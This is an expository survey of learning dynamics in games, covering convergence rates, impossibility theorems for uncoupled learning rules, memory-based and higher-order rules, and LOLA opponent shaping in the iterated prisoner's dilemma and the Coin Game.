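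According to *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), no pair of uncoupled players who cannot communicate can converge faster than t^(−1/4) in matrix games. The paper reaches that rate with a penalty that grows steeply as any action's probability approaches zero. Zhang (2026) showed in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* that if each player also sees the opponent's action, the duality gap falls to about √(d/t) in every round t with high probability. This matches the lower bound for bandit problems up to logarithmic factors.

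| What each player sees | Best proved last-iterate rate, zero-sum matrix games | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exact payoff of every action | 1/t | 100 |
| Own payoff and the opponent's action | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Own payoff only | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |

### Opponents who follow another rule

Mismatched rules can undo convergence even in the game f = xy. Let the x-player use the optimistic rule and the y-player plain gradient steps of the same size. The dynamics are linear, and the possible multipliers per step are the roots of

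λ³ − 2λ² + (1 + 2η²)λ − η² = 0.

The left-hand side is −η² at λ = 0 and η⁶ at λ = η², so one root lies between them. The product of all three roots is η², so the product of the other two is greater than 1, and play moves away from equilibrium for every step size. It moves slowly, with the distance doubling about every 14,000 steps at η = 0.1. A LookAhead player could still make play converge against such an opponent by using a forecast longer than η, but the optimistic rule's forecast is always one step long.

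Players can more safely use different learning rules when all the rules are optimistic, as in the best-iterate guarantee for constant-sum polymatrix games. This is because each optimistic rule's regret bound includes a negative term for the player's own movement, which the bound for plain gradient play lacks.

An opponent who does not learn can do more damage. Suppose an OMWU player tries to match the coin of an opponent who alternates between heads and tails. The payoff advantage of heads switches between 2 and −2, so cos ω is −1 and the mean of f² is 4. By the formula for oscillating payoffs, the player loses about 1.5η per round, compared with 0.5η under plain MWU. At η = 0.1 the OMWU loss is 0.15 per round, while always showing heads would have broken even.

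The same opponent is even worse for optimistic fictitious play, in which a player chooses a best response to the opponent's past play with the latest round counted twice. After the opponent shows heads, the player best-responds to heads, but the opponent switches to tails. The reverse happens after tails, so the player loses every round after the first. Yet *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved that when both players use this rule in a 2×2 zero-sum game with a single, interior equilibrium, their combined regret never exceeds a constant. Low regret in self-play therefore does not guarantee that a rule will do well against other opponents.

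The regret bound of Rakhlin and Sridharan holds against any opponent, but it contains the step size η times the sum of the squared forecast errors. With unpredictable payoffs and a constant η, that term grows in proportion to T. A step size of order 1/√T limits regret to order √T but slows learning against predictable opponents.

Ha and Luo's cautious rule automatically shrinks its steps when regret grows, which keeps regret at order √(T log d) against any opponent and constant in self-play. Abbadi and colleagues get a similar guarantee by adding a switching rule. Their method has a known regret limit when everyone uses it, so a player whose regret passes that limit can infer that someone is doing something else and switch to a rule designed for hostile opponents.

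## Can any learning rule reach equilibrium in every game?

The failures in the last section show only that particular rules don't always reach equilibrium. Game theorists have also proved several theorems showing that whole classes of rules cannot reach equilibrium in every game. Some anticipatory rules fall outside these classes because a forecast is a form of memory.

### Players who know only their own payoffs

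Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied uncoupled continuous-time rules of the form

dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i),

where x lists all the players' current strategies and u_i is player i's own payoff function. If F_i could also use the other players' payoffs, convergence would be easy in a game with a single equilibrium x*. Players who know all the payoffs can compute x* and follow dx/dt = x* − x. Hart and Mas-Colell did not assume that players try to earn more, so their result also covers rules that no sensible player would use.

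Their main example is Jordan's game, in which three players in a circle each show heads or tails and want to differ from the next player. Player i earns a_i for showing heads when the next player shows tails, 1 for showing tails when the next player shows heads, and 0 if the two match. If all the a_i are close to 1, the game has a single equilibrium, in which player 1 shows heads with probability a₃/(1 + a₃). This probability makes player 3 indifferent between heads and tails, so it depends only on player 3's payoffs. Likewise, each of the other players' probabilities depends only on the payoffs of the player before them.

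Now suppose that some uncoupled rule converges in all these games. Start from a₁ = a₂ = a₃ = 1, where everyone plays one half in equilibrium, and change a₃ slightly so that the equilibrium becomes (y, ½, ½). Player 1's strategy must stay fixed at this point. Player 1's own payoffs have not changed and the rule is uncoupled, so player 1's strategy must also stay fixed at (y, ½, ½) in the original game. This holds for every y near one half, so a small deviation by player 1 has no effect on player 1's own motion. Changing a₂ as well shows that player 3's deviation has no effect on it either. To first order, player 1's motion is c times player 2's deviation, for some number c. Similarly, player 2's motion is d times player 3's deviation, and player 3's is e times player 1's.

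The eigenvalues μ of this system satisfy μ³ = cde. If cde is not zero, its three cube roots are 120 degrees apart in the complex plane, so at least one has a positive real part. If cde is zero, all three eigenvalues are zero. So no rule can give all three eigenvalues negative real parts. The trace is zero here because the players don't know each other's payoffs, whereas in gradient play it was zero because payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy. The proof assumes that the rule is smooth and that convergence near the equilibrium is exponential.

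Strict equilibria can cause the same trouble when players choose from a continuum. In another of Hart and Mas-Colell's games, two players choose points in a disc, and near the centre each wants to be at twice the other's position. The only equilibrium is at the centre. A version with one coordinate shows why play leaves it. Any uncoupled rule has to approach a target that stays put, so near the centre

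dx/dt = −a(x − 2y) and dy/dt = −b(y − 2x),

with a and b positive. The determinant of this system is ab − 4ab = −3ab, which is negative, so one eigenvalue is positive however the players choose a and b.

The theorem applies to any family of games that contains all the games close to one of these examples. It doesn't conflict with convergence in zero-sum games, because there a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria, in which the players' actions may depend on each other. If the equilibrium concept involves no coordination, the learning process has to supply it, a principle Hart and Mas-Colell jokingly call a "Coordination Conservation Law".

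### What a memory changes

Hart and Mas-Colell noted that their impossibility result covers only rules in which a player's motion depends on the current strategies alone. Shamma and Arslan showed that uncoupled players can converge in Jordan's game if they have a form of memory, which the filter in derivative action provides.

The proof is still correct, and a player's deviation still has no direct effect on its own motion. But with the forecast, the linear system has six variables instead of three, and each player's running estimate decays at the filter's rate λ, so the trace is −3λ instead of zero. A negative trace allows all six eigenvalues to have negative real parts, and they do when the forecast length is inside the window derived earlier.

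### Learning as feedback control

Toonsi and Shamma developed this example into a general theory by treating learning as a control engineering problem. A player's rule turns a stream of payoffs, one number for each action, into a strategy, and the game turns everyone's strategies back into payoffs. The two form a loop, like a thermostat and a room, which the players want to settle at the equilibrium. Each player controls only its own strategy and sees only its own payoffs, so the control problem is decentralised.

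In their **higher-order rules**, a player keeps an ordinary rule, such as the replicator dynamics, but feeds it corrected payoffs. The correction takes three steps:

1. The player tracks a running average v of its payoff differences p, with dv/dt = p − v, and computes the gap y = p − v. If payoffs settle, the gap shrinks to zero.
2. The gap drives a memory ξ, which changes at the rate Eξ + Fy.
3. The player adds the correction Gξ + Hy to its payoffs.

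The matrices E, F, G and H differ from player to player. At an equilibrium, the gap and the memory are both zero, so the correction is also zero and does not move the equilibrium.

A theorem from control theory gives the condition for suitable matrices to exist. Roughly, however the players are split into two groups, any growing deviation must be one that the first group can correct or that affects the second group's payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma showed that this condition holds whenever the equilibrium is completely mixed and **regular**, meaning that the matrix that turns small changes in strategies into changes in payoff differences is invertible. A regular equilibrium is isolated, and in almost all finite games every equilibrium is regular.

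So for every such equilibrium, some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to it exponentially from nearby starting points. The same rule also works in all games whose payoffs are close enough to the original ones. Toonsi and Shamma (2023) proved this for gradient play in games made up of pairwise interactions. Toonsi and Shamma (2026) extended it to all finite games, to the replicator dynamics, and to groups in which some players use gradient play and others use the replicator dynamics. They also adapted the method to players who see only the payoff of the action they just took, but in that setting they proved only that strategies converge with positive probability.

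Sometimes a single player with a memory is enough. In Jordan's game, suppose that only player 1 anticipates while the others follow the plain gradient. Ordinary derivative action with a filter fails, because the rates s at which deviations grow or decay then solve

s⁴ + λs³ + (1 + γλ)s + λ = 0.

This polynomial has no s² term, and a polynomial whose roots all have negative real parts never lacks a term. If player 1 instead applies derivative action to the gap y and uses a very fast filter, the equation becomes

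s⁴ + s³ + γs² + s + 1 = 0,

and all its roots have negative real parts when γ is above 2. Toonsi and Shamma simulated this rule with γ = 5 and λ = 50, and all three players converged to one half.

These theorems prove that suitable matrices exist, but they don't show how players could find them. Once the matrices are chosen, a player can run the rule without knowing anyone else's payoffs, but choosing them requires knowing the game.

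### No single rule fits every game

Toonsi and Shamma proved in 2023 that no linear higher-order form of gradient play can reach equilibrium in every game with the same matrices. Such a rule would have let players learn without knowing the game. If a rule of this form converges in Jordan's game, multiplying player 1's payoffs by some positive constant makes it fail, even though this changes neither the players' incentives nor the equilibrium. For the rule with γ = 5 and λ = 50, the equilibrium is stable only if the constant lies between about ¼ and 8, so counting player 1's payoffs in cents instead of dollars, which multiplies them by 100, would destabilise it.

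In 2026 they proved a similar result for almost any smooth higher-order rule, using two games that differ only in who affects whom. In a version with two actions per player, players 1 and 2 each want to match the player they watch, while players 3 and 4 each want to differ from the player they watch.

| | Pairwise game | Cyclic game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 watches | player 4 | player 2 |
| Player 2 watches | player 3 | player 3 |
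| Player 3 watches | player 2 | player 4 |
| Player 4 watches | player 1 | player 1 |

At the mixed equilibrium of both games, every player chooses each action with probability one half. The pairwise game is two separate games of matching pennies, and gradient play has eigenvalues i and −i, each twice. In the cyclic game, the eigenvalues are 1, −1, i and −i.

The players may now use any memories they like. The linearised system of the cyclic game differs from that of the pairwise game only in that the effects of players 2 and 4 on the others are swapped. This swaps two columns of the matrix, which reverses the sign of its determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so if all of them have negative real parts, its sign depends only on the number of variables, which is the same in both games. A rule that makes one equilibrium stable must therefore make the other unstable.

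Toonsi and Shamma proved this for any even number of actions. In their example, with four actions per player, an anticipatory form of the replicator dynamics learns the equilibrium of the cyclic game but not that of the pairwise game.

These negative results cover a narrower class of rules than Hart and Mas-Colell's result does. Toonsi and Shamma's players react to a stream of payoffs and don't even use their own payoff functions. A player that knew its own payoff function could divide payoffs by their range, which would remove the problem with cents and dollars. It could also see which players' strategies affect its payoff, and so tell the cyclic game from the pairwise one.

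### Memory that has to be unstable

The mixed equilibrium of a 2×2 coordination game is regular, so some higher-order rule can learn it. Any such rule must have an unstable memory, which can grow without limit even when its input is steady.

To see why, scale the game so that plain gradient play has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and suppose that payoff differences grow like e^(st). Player i's memory then multiplies its response by some factor K_i(s), so a deviation can grow at the rate s if

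s² = K₁(s)K₂(s).

At s = 0, payoffs are steady and the corrections vanish, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. For very large s, the left side is larger because the factors stay bounded. If both memories are stable, the factors change continuously in between, so the two sides are equal at some positive s, and deviations can grow at that rate. If a memory is unstable, a factor jumps from plus to minus infinity at some positive s, and the two sides may then never be equal. Toonsi and Shamma derive the result from a general principle about **strong stabilisation**, the problem of stabilising a system with a controller that is itself stable.

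A pair of learning rules illustrates the drawback in a game where both players earn 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. When both players start by showing heads three quarters of the time, play settles at the mixed equilibrium. But when player 1 uses the same rule outside the game, with a constant payoff of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, its memory grows exponentially and its corrections outweigh the payoffs. It ends up always showing tails, which earns it 0.

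Toonsi and Shamma therefore propose a minimum standard, the **asymptotic best-response property**, which requires a player's payoff to approach that of the best action whenever the payoffs to the player's actions converge. Gradient play and the replicator dynamics meet this standard, and Toonsi and Shamma proved that adding a stable memory preserves it. With stable memories, players can still learn the isolated, completely mixed equilibria of two-player zero-sum games and of networks of such games. In games made up of pairwise interactions, they also converge to any strict equilibrium if they start close enough to it.

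The standard does not rule out every mixed equilibrium of a coordination game. Toonsi and Shamma give a 3×3 example with three strict equilibria, three partly mixed ones and one completely mixed one. Near the completely mixed equilibrium, gradient play has eigenvalues ±1.17 ± 0.20i. Because of this slight rotation, ordinary anticipation can make the equilibrium stable, but only for forecast lengths between about 0.83 and 0.85. Even then, the equilibrium attracts play only from a relatively small region around it.

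### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Toonsi and Shamma's existence theorem leaves out equilibria that are not isolated. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) uses a game with such equilibria to prove an impossibility result that holds even if the players know all the payoffs. The result covers every deterministic rule under which the next strategies depend continuously on the current ones and play does not change at any Nash equilibrium.

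They call a rule Nash convergent if some continuous height function on the strategy profiles always falls while play is away from equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. Their counterexample is a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1986. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
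| Centre | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. A line of equilibria connects each one to the next, and one player is indifferent along each line. The six lines form a closed loop.

Suppose some rule is Nash convergent in this game. The profiles with a height just above the minimum form a thin tube around the loop, and after a long enough time, play from every starting point is inside the tube. The whole strategy space has no holes, so we can shrink the loop to a single point within it. If we run the rule for that same length of time from every stage of the shrinking, the original loop doesn't move, because it consists of equilibria, and all the later stages end up inside the tube. The loop would then shrink to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the tube goes around a hole.

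Nash convergence requires more than every path ending at an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues discuss a flow on a disc in which every point drifts upwards and slows to a halt at the rim. No height function exists for this flow, because paths lead from the bottom of the rim to the top. Small disturbances could push play back along the rim to the bottom, where it would start across again. If the rim is the loop of equilibria, the rule is not Nash convergent even though every path ends at an equilibrium. The theorem therefore rules out only convergence that survives small disturbances. The abstract of the longer version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), suggests a stronger result, because it refers to starting points that never end up at an equilibrium.

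Games with loops of equilibria are exceptional. For any nondegenerate game, Milionis and colleagues describe a rule in which players pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it, at a speed proportional to how much they could gain by deviating. The players must first compute that equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete. Milionis and colleagues conjecture that finding any Nash convergent rule for nondegenerate games is equally hard.

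Milionis and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for approximate equilibria. It holds for a set of games with positive measure, so it is not limited to exceptional cases, and it covers approximation errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But it assumes that play stops at every approximate equilibrium, and most learning rules keep moving there. The paper leaves open how far the theorems extend to optimistic rules, which remember past payoffs.

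### Random search with a short memory

None of these theorems covers players who act at random. Such players could in principle try strategies until they reach an equilibrium, but no player can recognise an equilibrium alone. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, asked how much players must remember to solve this problem. Their players know their own payoffs and see everyone's actions after each round.

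A learning rule that remembers only the last round cannot always find an equilibrium, even a pure one. Hart and Mas-Colell give a 3×3 game with one pure equilibrium where, in every cell, at least one player is best-replying. A best-replying player must repeat its action, because it doesn't know the other player's payoffs and the current cell could be the equilibrium. So at most one player can change its action in any round, and play that starts outside the equilibrium never reaches it.

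A learning rule that uses only the last two rounds reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one. If those two rounds were identical and a player's action was a best reply, the player repeats it. Otherwise, the player picks an action uniformly at random. Once the players happen to play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it forever. The search is slow, taking roughly as many rounds as the square of the number of action profiles. With ten players and two actions each, that is about a million rounds.

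To find a mixed equilibrium, the players look for repeated blocks of K rounds. When a block repeats, each player checks whether its own action frequencies in the block are close to a best reply to the others' frequencies. If all players pass this check, they stop updating their memories and play those frequencies as mixed strategies from then on. Any player who fails breaks the pattern, and the search continues. The players reach an approximate equilibrium with probability one in every game whose payoffs stay within a known bound.

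The waiting time is now extremely long. For two players with two actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof uses blocks of 80 rounds. Random play repeats such a block with probability 4⁻⁸⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸.

The players need a memory that they can freeze. If they recall only the last R rounds, their mixing probabilities cannot converge to equilibrium in every game. At a completely mixed equilibrium, the players will eventually happen to repeat the same action profile for R rounds. Player 1 then recalls exactly what it would recall in another game where its own payoffs are the same but the repeated profile is the equilibrium. It cannot tell the two games apart, yet it would have to keep mixing in the first and stop mixing in the second.

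### What should count as natural learning?

The rules in the possibility results are formally uncoupled, but it is doubtful whether any of them describes learning. One way to compare them is by Toonsi and Shamma's standard, that a rule should lead to a best response once payoffs have settled.

| Rule | What it reaches | From where | Best-responds to settled payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative action with a fast filter | mixed equilibria whose forecast windows overlap | nearby | yes |
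| Higher-order rule fitted to the game | any regular completely mixed equilibrium | nearby | guaranteed only with a stable memory |
| Random search, two rounds of recall | a pure equilibrium, if one exists | anywhere | only if the others keep repeating the same actions |
| Random search with a memory that freezes | an approximate equilibrium | anywhere | no |

The two-round searcher does badly against an opponent who shows heads 90 per cent of the time. Each time the opponent shows tails, the searcher goes back to choosing at random, although the opponent's strategy has not changed. The searcher with a freezing memory never reacts again once it has settled.

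Requiring players to act more sensibly rules out random search. Hart and Mas-Colell note that in Jordan's game, players who merely avoid whichever of their two actions is currently worse always play a best reply, and so never converge. Hart and Mas-Colell's random search works because players sometimes choose actions that look foolish given what they have just seen.

Anticipation with a stable memory comes closest to natural learning, but only local theorems support it in general games. Toonsi and Shamma's proofs linearise the game around the equilibrium, so they do not show how close play has to start. In a game with several equilibria, a rule that converges near each of them may still cycle between them. None of these theorems provides a deterministic uncoupled rule that reaches mixed equilibria from every starting point, even when the equilibrium is unique and regular.

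## What does LOLA add to prediction?

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA. Each player uses the other's payoffs to predict the other's next update, as in LookAhead, and also to change that update in its own favour. LOLA is therefore not uncoupled, so most of the impossibility theorems in the last section do not apply to it.

### From predicting a step to changing it

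Let player 1 choose x and player 2 choose y, with payoffs u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y). A LOLA player assumes that its opponent is a **naive learner**, which treats the other player's current strategy as fixed and takes a plain gradient step of length α. Player 1 therefore expects player 2 to move by

Δ = α ∂u₂/∂y.

LookAhead and LOLA players both evaluate their payoff at the predicted point, u₁(x, y + Δ), but they differentiate it differently. A LookAhead player treats Δ as a fixed number. A LOLA player takes into account that Δ depends on x, because player 1's strategy affects which way player 2 wants to move. By the chain rule, and to first order in α, the LOLA player's gradient is

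∂u₁/∂x + α (∂²u₁/∂x∂y)(∂u₂/∂y) + α (∂²u₂/∂x∂y)(∂u₁/∂y).

∂u₁/∂x is the plain gradient. The middle term is the **LookAhead term**, which adjusts player 1's update to account for player 2's predicted update. The right-hand term is the **shaping term**. It multiplies the effect of x on player 2's gradient by the value to player 1 of a change in y, so it favors strategies that steer player 2's update in a direction that helps player 1.

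Foerster, Chen and colleagues kept the plain gradient and the shaping term but dropped the LookAhead term, because they wanted to study influence on the opponent's learning. They left the effect of the dropped term for future work. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) restored it in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, and most later papers use "LOLA" for the version with all three parts. Below, "original LOLA" refers to the version without the LookAhead term, and "full LOLA" to the version with it.

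*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) proves that the same split holds beyond gradient learners, whenever the opponent's behaviour depends on an internal state that changes by a differentiable rule. That state could be, for example, the opponent's beliefs about a hidden role. LOLA is the case in which the state is the opponent's strategy parameters. The paper's "direct" term, evaluated at the opponent's updated state, contains both the plain gradient and the LookAhead term.

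### In zero-sum games, shaping is extra damping

In the game f = xy, the x-player wants f to be small and expects the y-player to move to y + αx. A LOLA player therefore minimises

x(y + αx) = xy + αx²,

whose derivative is y + 2αx, compared with y + αx under LookAhead. The extra αx is the shaping term. If x is positive, it pushes x down further, because a smaller x would make the y-player raise y by less.

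When both players use full LOLA, each step multiplies the position by 1 − 2ηα + iη. The table compares the rules at η = α = 0.1.

| Rule | Parts of the gradient | x-player's gradient | Distance factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | plain | y | 1.0050 |
| LookAhead | plain, LookAhead term | y + αx | 0.9950 |
| Original LOLA | plain, shaping term | y + αx | 0.9950 |
| Full LOLA | all three | y + 2αx | 0.9851 |

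After 500 steps, full LOLA reduces an initial distance of 1 to about 0.0005, compared with 0.083 under LookAhead. But with α = η, full LOLA converges only when η is below √3/2, about 0.87, while the limit for LookAhead is 1.

Shaping has the same effect here as a longer forecast. A LookAhead player with a forecast of length 2α has exactly the same gradient, y + 2αx, and the same is true in any bilinear zero-sum game. This happens because the LookAhead term and the shaping term are equal whenever u₂ is a constant multiple of u₁. The multiple is −1 in zero-sum games and 1 in games where both players have the same payoff. In both kinds of game, original LOLA is the same rule as LookAhead with twice the forecast length, up to terms of order α². The two rules differ only when the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree.

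### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard game of this mixed kind. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Each player therefore always does better by defecting, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

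A LOLA player still defects when the prisoner's dilemma is played only once. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, player 1's payoff is −2 − p + 2q. Neither player's payoff contains a product of p and q, so all the mixed second derivatives are zero, and both the LookAhead term and the shaping term vanish. Player 1 can influence how player 2 learns only if player 1's actions can depend on what player 2 does.

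In the **iterated prisoner's dilemma**, the same two players play repeatedly and discount future payoffs by a factor γ per round. A **memory-one policy** responds only to the previous round, so five probabilities of cooperating describe it fully: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. **Tit-for-tat**, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, is a memory-one policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Foerster, Chen and colleagues justify the short memory by citing William Press and Freeman Dyson, who proved that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the game to be played with a memory of one round.

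Given two memory-one policies, the outcomes of successive rounds form a Markov chain with four states. Let s be the probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, P the matrix of transition probabilities and r₁ the list of player 1's payoffs. Player 1's average discounted payoff per round is then

(1 − γ) sᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹ r₁.

The players can differentiate this formula exactly, without simulating any games.

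By the folk theorem, the iterated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria when players are patient enough. Mutual defection is one of them and yields −2 per round. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat against itself is also an equilibrium if γ is at least ½, and it yields −1 per round. At γ = 0.96, the value used in the experiments, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, a discounted average of −1.92 per round.

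### How the shaping term favours reciprocity

A smaller version of the game can be solved by hand. Suppose that player 1 cooperates with probability r after player 2 has cooperated and always defects after player 2 has defected. Player 2 ignores the past and cooperates with probability q. If the players care only about long-run averages, player 1 cooperates in a fraction rq of the rounds, and the payoffs are

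u₁ = −2 + (2 − r)q and u₂ = −2 + (2r − 1)q.

By cooperating more, player 2 gives up one unit and gets back 2r, so a naive player 2 learns to cooperate if r is above ½ and to defect if r is below it.

Player 1's plain gradient with respect to r is −q. When q is fixed, rewarding cooperation only reduces player 1's payoff, so a naive player 1 lowers r. A LookAhead player 1 replaces q with its forecast, q + α(2r − 1), so its gradient is −[q + α(2r − 1)]. The forecast is a probability, so it cannot be negative, and this player never raises r either. Once r falls below ½, player 2 cooperates less and less, until both players earn −2.

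The shaping term adds 2α(2 − r), which is always positive because raising r makes player 2's gradient more favourable to cooperation, and player 1 benefits when player 2 cooperates. When r = q = ½ and α = 0.3, the plain gradient is −0.5, and the LookAhead term is zero because player 2 is indifferent and is not about to move. The shaping term is 0.9, which brings the total to 0.4, so a LOLA player becomes more willing to reciprocate.

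Reciprocity can favor one player. If a LOLA player 1 faces a naive player 2 from this starting point, with very small steps of equal size, play settles at r = ½ and q = 0.9. Player 1 earns −0.65 per round, more than the −1 from mutual cooperation. Player 2 earns −2, the same as from mutual defection, although it cooperates in nine rounds out of ten. The LOLA player rewards cooperation just enough to keep player 2 from learning to defect.

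### The original experiments

Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA players on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and on iterated matching pennies, with memory-one policies and 50 training runs for each pairing. Players computed exact gradients in one version and estimated them from batches of 4,000 sampled games in the other. The table gives the average payoff per round at the end of training, with standard deviations across runs in brackets.

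| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Play consistent with the matching pennies equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | −1.98 (0.14) | 0 (0.37) | 0% |
| LOLA, exact gradients | −1.06 (0.19) | 0 (0.02) | 98.8% |
| Naive, sampled gradients | −1.98 (0.00) | 0 (0.19) | 13.2% |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | −1.17 (0.34) | 0 (0.06) | 93.2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive pairs learned to defect, while the LOLA pairs came close to the payoff of full cooperation. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the researchers were surprised when tit-for-tat emerged. Foerster, Chen and colleagues scored 81% of play by exact LOLA pairs as tit-for-tat. The naive pairs scored 20.8% on the same measure even though they earned almost exactly the payoff of mutual defection, so the payoffs are better evidence of cooperation than these percentages.

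Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) replicated this result in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* before using LOLA as a baseline. They reran the exact-gradient experiment with the original payoffs. Their LOLA pairs averaged −1.04 and their naive pairs −1.98.

In repeated matching pennies, exact naive learners ended up with nearly deterministic strategies that their opponents could exploit, whereas LOLA players settled at the only equilibrium, showing heads half the time in every state. Because the repeated game is zero-sum, original LOLA is practically the same as LookAhead there. The improvement is therefore evidence that anticipation damps cycles, and it should not be credited to shaping.

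Foerster, Chen and colleagues also played different learning rules against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. A second-order LOLA player assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA instead of naive learning. Each entry below is the average payoff to the player named in the row.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
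| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

Switching from naive learning to LOLA raised a player's payoff against all three opponents. LOLA also earned more than the naive learner when the two met, as in the hand-worked example. Unlike in that example, the naive learner did better against LOLA than against another naive learner. Second-order LOLA earned less than ordinary LOLA against both opponents it faced, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues took as a sign that players would not be drawn into an arms race of higher-order learning. They tested only gradient-based learners, and noted that an adversary who searched more widely might still exploit LOLA.

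In a tournament against four older learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies.

The last experiment used the Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had proposed as a richer prisoner's dilemma. A red and a blue player move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear one at a time. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. The players' policies were recurrent neural networks, so nobody could compute exact gradients. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA players picked up were their own colour.

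If a share c of the coins goes to the player of the same colour, each coin adds an average of 1 − 2(1 − c) = 2c − 1 points to the players' combined score. That average is 0 when players collect coins indiscriminately, 0.6 when c is 80%, and 1 under full cooperation.

### Reaching an equilibrium and reaching a good one

LOLA's distinctive result is about which equilibrium the players reach. Mutual defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium, so naive learners who reach it succeed by the standard of the convergence theorems in the earlier sections, even though each player earns at least half a point less than players in LOLA pairs do in the same game.

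Letcher and colleagues separated the effects of prediction and shaping by training several rules on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, 300 times each, from initial policies scattered around a one-half chance of cooperating. Full LOLA mostly learned tit-for-tat, with an average loss close to 1 per round. LookAhead, which is full LOLA without the shaping term, mostly learned to defect. So did naive learners and two rules that change the gradient only to make play more stable. Original LOLA had already reached cooperation without the LookAhead term, so the two papers together show that the shaping term is responsible for the cooperation. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) includes extragradient among the methods that end in mutual defection from random starting points.

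A forecast alone therefore does not lead players to a better equilibrium in this game. In a game with only one equilibrium, such as matching pennies, players need only damping. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can reach a bad outcome without cycling, and a rule that converges reliably may just reach mutual defection more reliably. However, the shaping term can be nonzero at an equilibrium and so push players away from it, a problem the next section examines.

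LOLA does not guarantee a good outcome for both players. Its shaping term weights player 2's movements only by their effect on player 1's payoff. LOLA pairs cooperate because each player gains by rewarding the other's cooperation, but when only one player shapes, that player can keep most of the gain.

### What a LOLA player has to know

The formula for the gradient requires three kinds of information about the opponent:

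- the opponent's current strategy parameters, at which the player evaluates all the derivatives;
- the opponent's payoff function, which determines its gradient and how that gradient changes with x;
- the opponent's learning rule, including its step size.

LOLA's shaping term uses the same information as LookAhead and requires only one more derivative. Willi and colleagues point out that α is the step size a LOLA player assumes its opponent uses, which may differ from the actual one. The assumption that the opponent is a naive learner is also wrong whenever two LOLA players meet.

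**Opponent modelling** removes the need to see the opponent's parameters. The player records the opponent's actions, fits a copy of its policy by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable), and uses the copy in the LOLA update. With memory-one policies, the player has to estimate only five probabilities. Neural networks are harder to model because many different sets of parameters produce the same policy, such as those that differ only in the order of the network's internal units. In the Coin Game, the share of own-colour coins fell from about 80% to about 60% when LOLA players had to model each other. By the formula above, their combined gain fell from 0.6 to 0.2 points per coin, so they lost two thirds of the benefit of cooperating.

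The player still has to know the opponent's payoffs and assume how the opponent learns. Lee and colleagues entered a version of this kind, which used observed actions and both payoff matrices, in tournaments against newer rules. It came second of nine in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and sixth of seven in matching pennies. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation paid 3 and mutual defection 1, it earned 2.90 a round against a naive learner, which earned 2.60.

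### Estimating the shaping term from samples

Players who cannot compute their expected payoff must estimate its gradient from games they have played. The usual method rests on the identity

d/dθ E[f(a)] = E[f(a) · d/dθ ln p(a; θ)],

where a is a sampled action, p(a; θ) is its probability under parameters θ, and f(a) is the payoff. The player averages payoffs multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the actions that led to them. The shaping term needs a second derivative, which measures how player 2's gradient changes with player 1's parameters, and estimates of second derivatives are much noisier. This is why the original experiments used batches of 4,000 games.

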